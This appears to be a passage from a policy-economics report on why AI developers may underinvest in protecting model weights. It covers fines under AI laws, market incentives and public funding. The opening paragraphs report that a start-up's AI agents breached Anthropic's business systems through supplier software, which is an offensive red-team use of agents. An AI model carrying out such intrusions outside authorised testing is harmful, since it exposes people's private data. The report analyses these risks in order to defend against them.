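In October 2026, a months-old security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. They got in through business software Anthropic used. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

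Anthropic called the affected systems a "limited set". It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. The intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for outside researchers. Cathedral, which sells security and so gains from the publicity, said it had followed research standards.

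Less than a month later, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% on their first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An executive could take this as proof that investors don't care about such intrusions.

But the offering can't show what the shares would have sold for without the intrusion. The 0.84% average fall that Kamiya and colleagues found after data breaches would be about $15 billion at Anthropic's value, and nobody could detect it within a 17% rise. The intruders never reached the weights, so the episode fits Ladish's point about minor incidents but doesn't test his claim about a stolen model.

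Tangermann mentions another case from October, in which the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room used by the company's executives. He has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the case shows why levels 3 and above have to cover employees as well as outsiders.

### Fines under AI laws

Three recent laws deal with the security of advanced AI models, but only the EU's sets a security requirement of its own.

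The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has only been able to impose these fines since August 2026, so executives have little record from which to estimate how likely a fine is.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of security, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar approach.

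The next table compares the maximum fines the example company would face if it developed such models with those for a developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its revenue was running above that rate. The last row covers personal data, under the privacy law described earlier.

| Law | What it requires for security | Example company | Developer with $30 billion revenue |
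|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection of the model | $60 million | $900 million |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| GDPR | Protection of personal data | $80 million | $1.2 billion |

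The larger developer earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. Even under the AI Act, its expected fine is small. Suppose a quarter of thefts come to light and the Commission imposes the maximum in a fifth of those cases. The expected fine per theft is then

$$0.25 \times 0.2 \times \$900 \text{ million} = \$45 \text{ million}$$

If better security costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 5 percentage points, the threat of a fine adds only $2.25 million a year to what that security is worth to the developer. If a theft would do $100 billion of harm, even a maximum fine that was certain to be imposed would equal less than 1% of the harm. Raising the maximum would strengthen the incentive only up to the amount the developer could pay.

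Oddly, a developer that loses its customers' personal data can face a larger fine under the GDPR than one that loses a dangerous model, although the stolen model could do far more damage. The laws could still be useful in ways the formula doesn't include. Customers, investors and courts can read what the company promised in its published framework, and a regulator can ask about security before anything goes wrong.

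### Who pays for a safer model

Business customers might make up for weak laws by paying more for a better-protected model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such mistakes rarer.

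Tsoy notes that the formula for the cost of these mistakes is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for breaches, so each company decides by the same rule when to stop spending. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a better chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its competitors, so part of its gain is their loss. The provider may spend too little. Its training benefits every agency at once, but it has to bargain with each of them over the price and receives only part of what they gain. When the agencies pay a subscription and still do some training of their own, the provider chooses the amount

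$$n = \left(m\,\phi\,\rho\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

Here *m* is the number of agencies, φ is the provider's bargaining power, and ρ measures how well its general training carries over to each agency's work. A unit of training costs an agency λ and the provider λₚ. The best amount of training for the industry follows the same formula without φ. With ten agencies, equal costs, and both φ and ρ at one half, the provider receives half of the benefit and chooses 6.25 units of training, a quarter of the 25 that would be best for the industry.

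All the agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they don't do this when each negotiates separately. A minimum standard for the provider can correct this, and in Tsoy's model it never reduces total safety investment. But if the standard is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy's paper covers ordinary mistakes and excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't directly measure the incentive to protect weights. But the same reasoning suggests that this incentive is even weaker than the incentive to reduce ordinary mistakes. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes because each mistake costs it money. It gains almost nothing when the provider prevents the theft of the weights, and might even benefit if a thief offered the same model more cheaply. Most of the people a theft would hurt are not customers, so they can't negotiate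 with the provider over price.

### Reasons to expect more security

For the largest developers, the owners may have more at stake than Ladish's argument allows. If the theft of its weights would reduce Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value by 5%, shareholders would lose $87.5 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5% would then save them about $4.4 billion a year, enough to pay for a $40 billion facility in about nine years. If the theft reduced the value by only 0.5%, the saving would be $0.44 billion a year, and the facility would never be worth building. Nobody has seen how a confirmed theft of weights affects the price of a large AI company, so an executive could defend either figure.

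Customers already push developers to protect customer data, and some of that protection, such as good login controls and monitoring, also makes the model weights harder to steal. But protecting the weights can require much more than customers demand. A customer might ask for strict limits on who reads its documents without caring whether the developer trains its next model in a shielded building.

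Governments have a stronger reason to care about theft by other states. After Cathedral's announcement, an unnamed Trump administration official worried that China might not be far behind a start-up founded by "a bunch of kids". A government can make security a condition of its contracts, as it does with defence companies, but Ladish warned that this may not be enough. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, but Chinese hackers stole many of the designs by starting with less secure suppliers. The intruders at Anthropic also got in through a supplier's software.

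A government could instead pay for security that a company has no commercial reason to buy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment of this kind, drawing on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry and government. Several of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and the paper discloses that this company could profit from the advice. The economic case for public money is still reasonable, because the public receives most of the benefit. However, it is difficult to avoid paying for protection that the developer would have bought anyway.

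The remaining counterargument is that stolen weights may be less useful than they seem. Ord points out that newer models often improve their answers by doing far more computation each time someone uses them. A thief avoids the cost of training but must still pay for this computation. If a model cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run at a commercial scale, stealing it would save a rival only a sixth of the $6 billion needed to train it and run it for the first year. A thief with a given number of chips could also run fewer copies of a model that needs more computation.

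This lowers the value of the weights to a commercial competitor, but less so to an attacker who needs only a few answers. Someone who wants help with a single weapon doesn't have to serve millions of customers, and a powerful government may already have the chips. Ord also describes a case in which developers do the extra computation during training and then train a new model to give the improved answers directly. Anyone who steals the new model's weights gets the benefit of that computation without having to repeat it.
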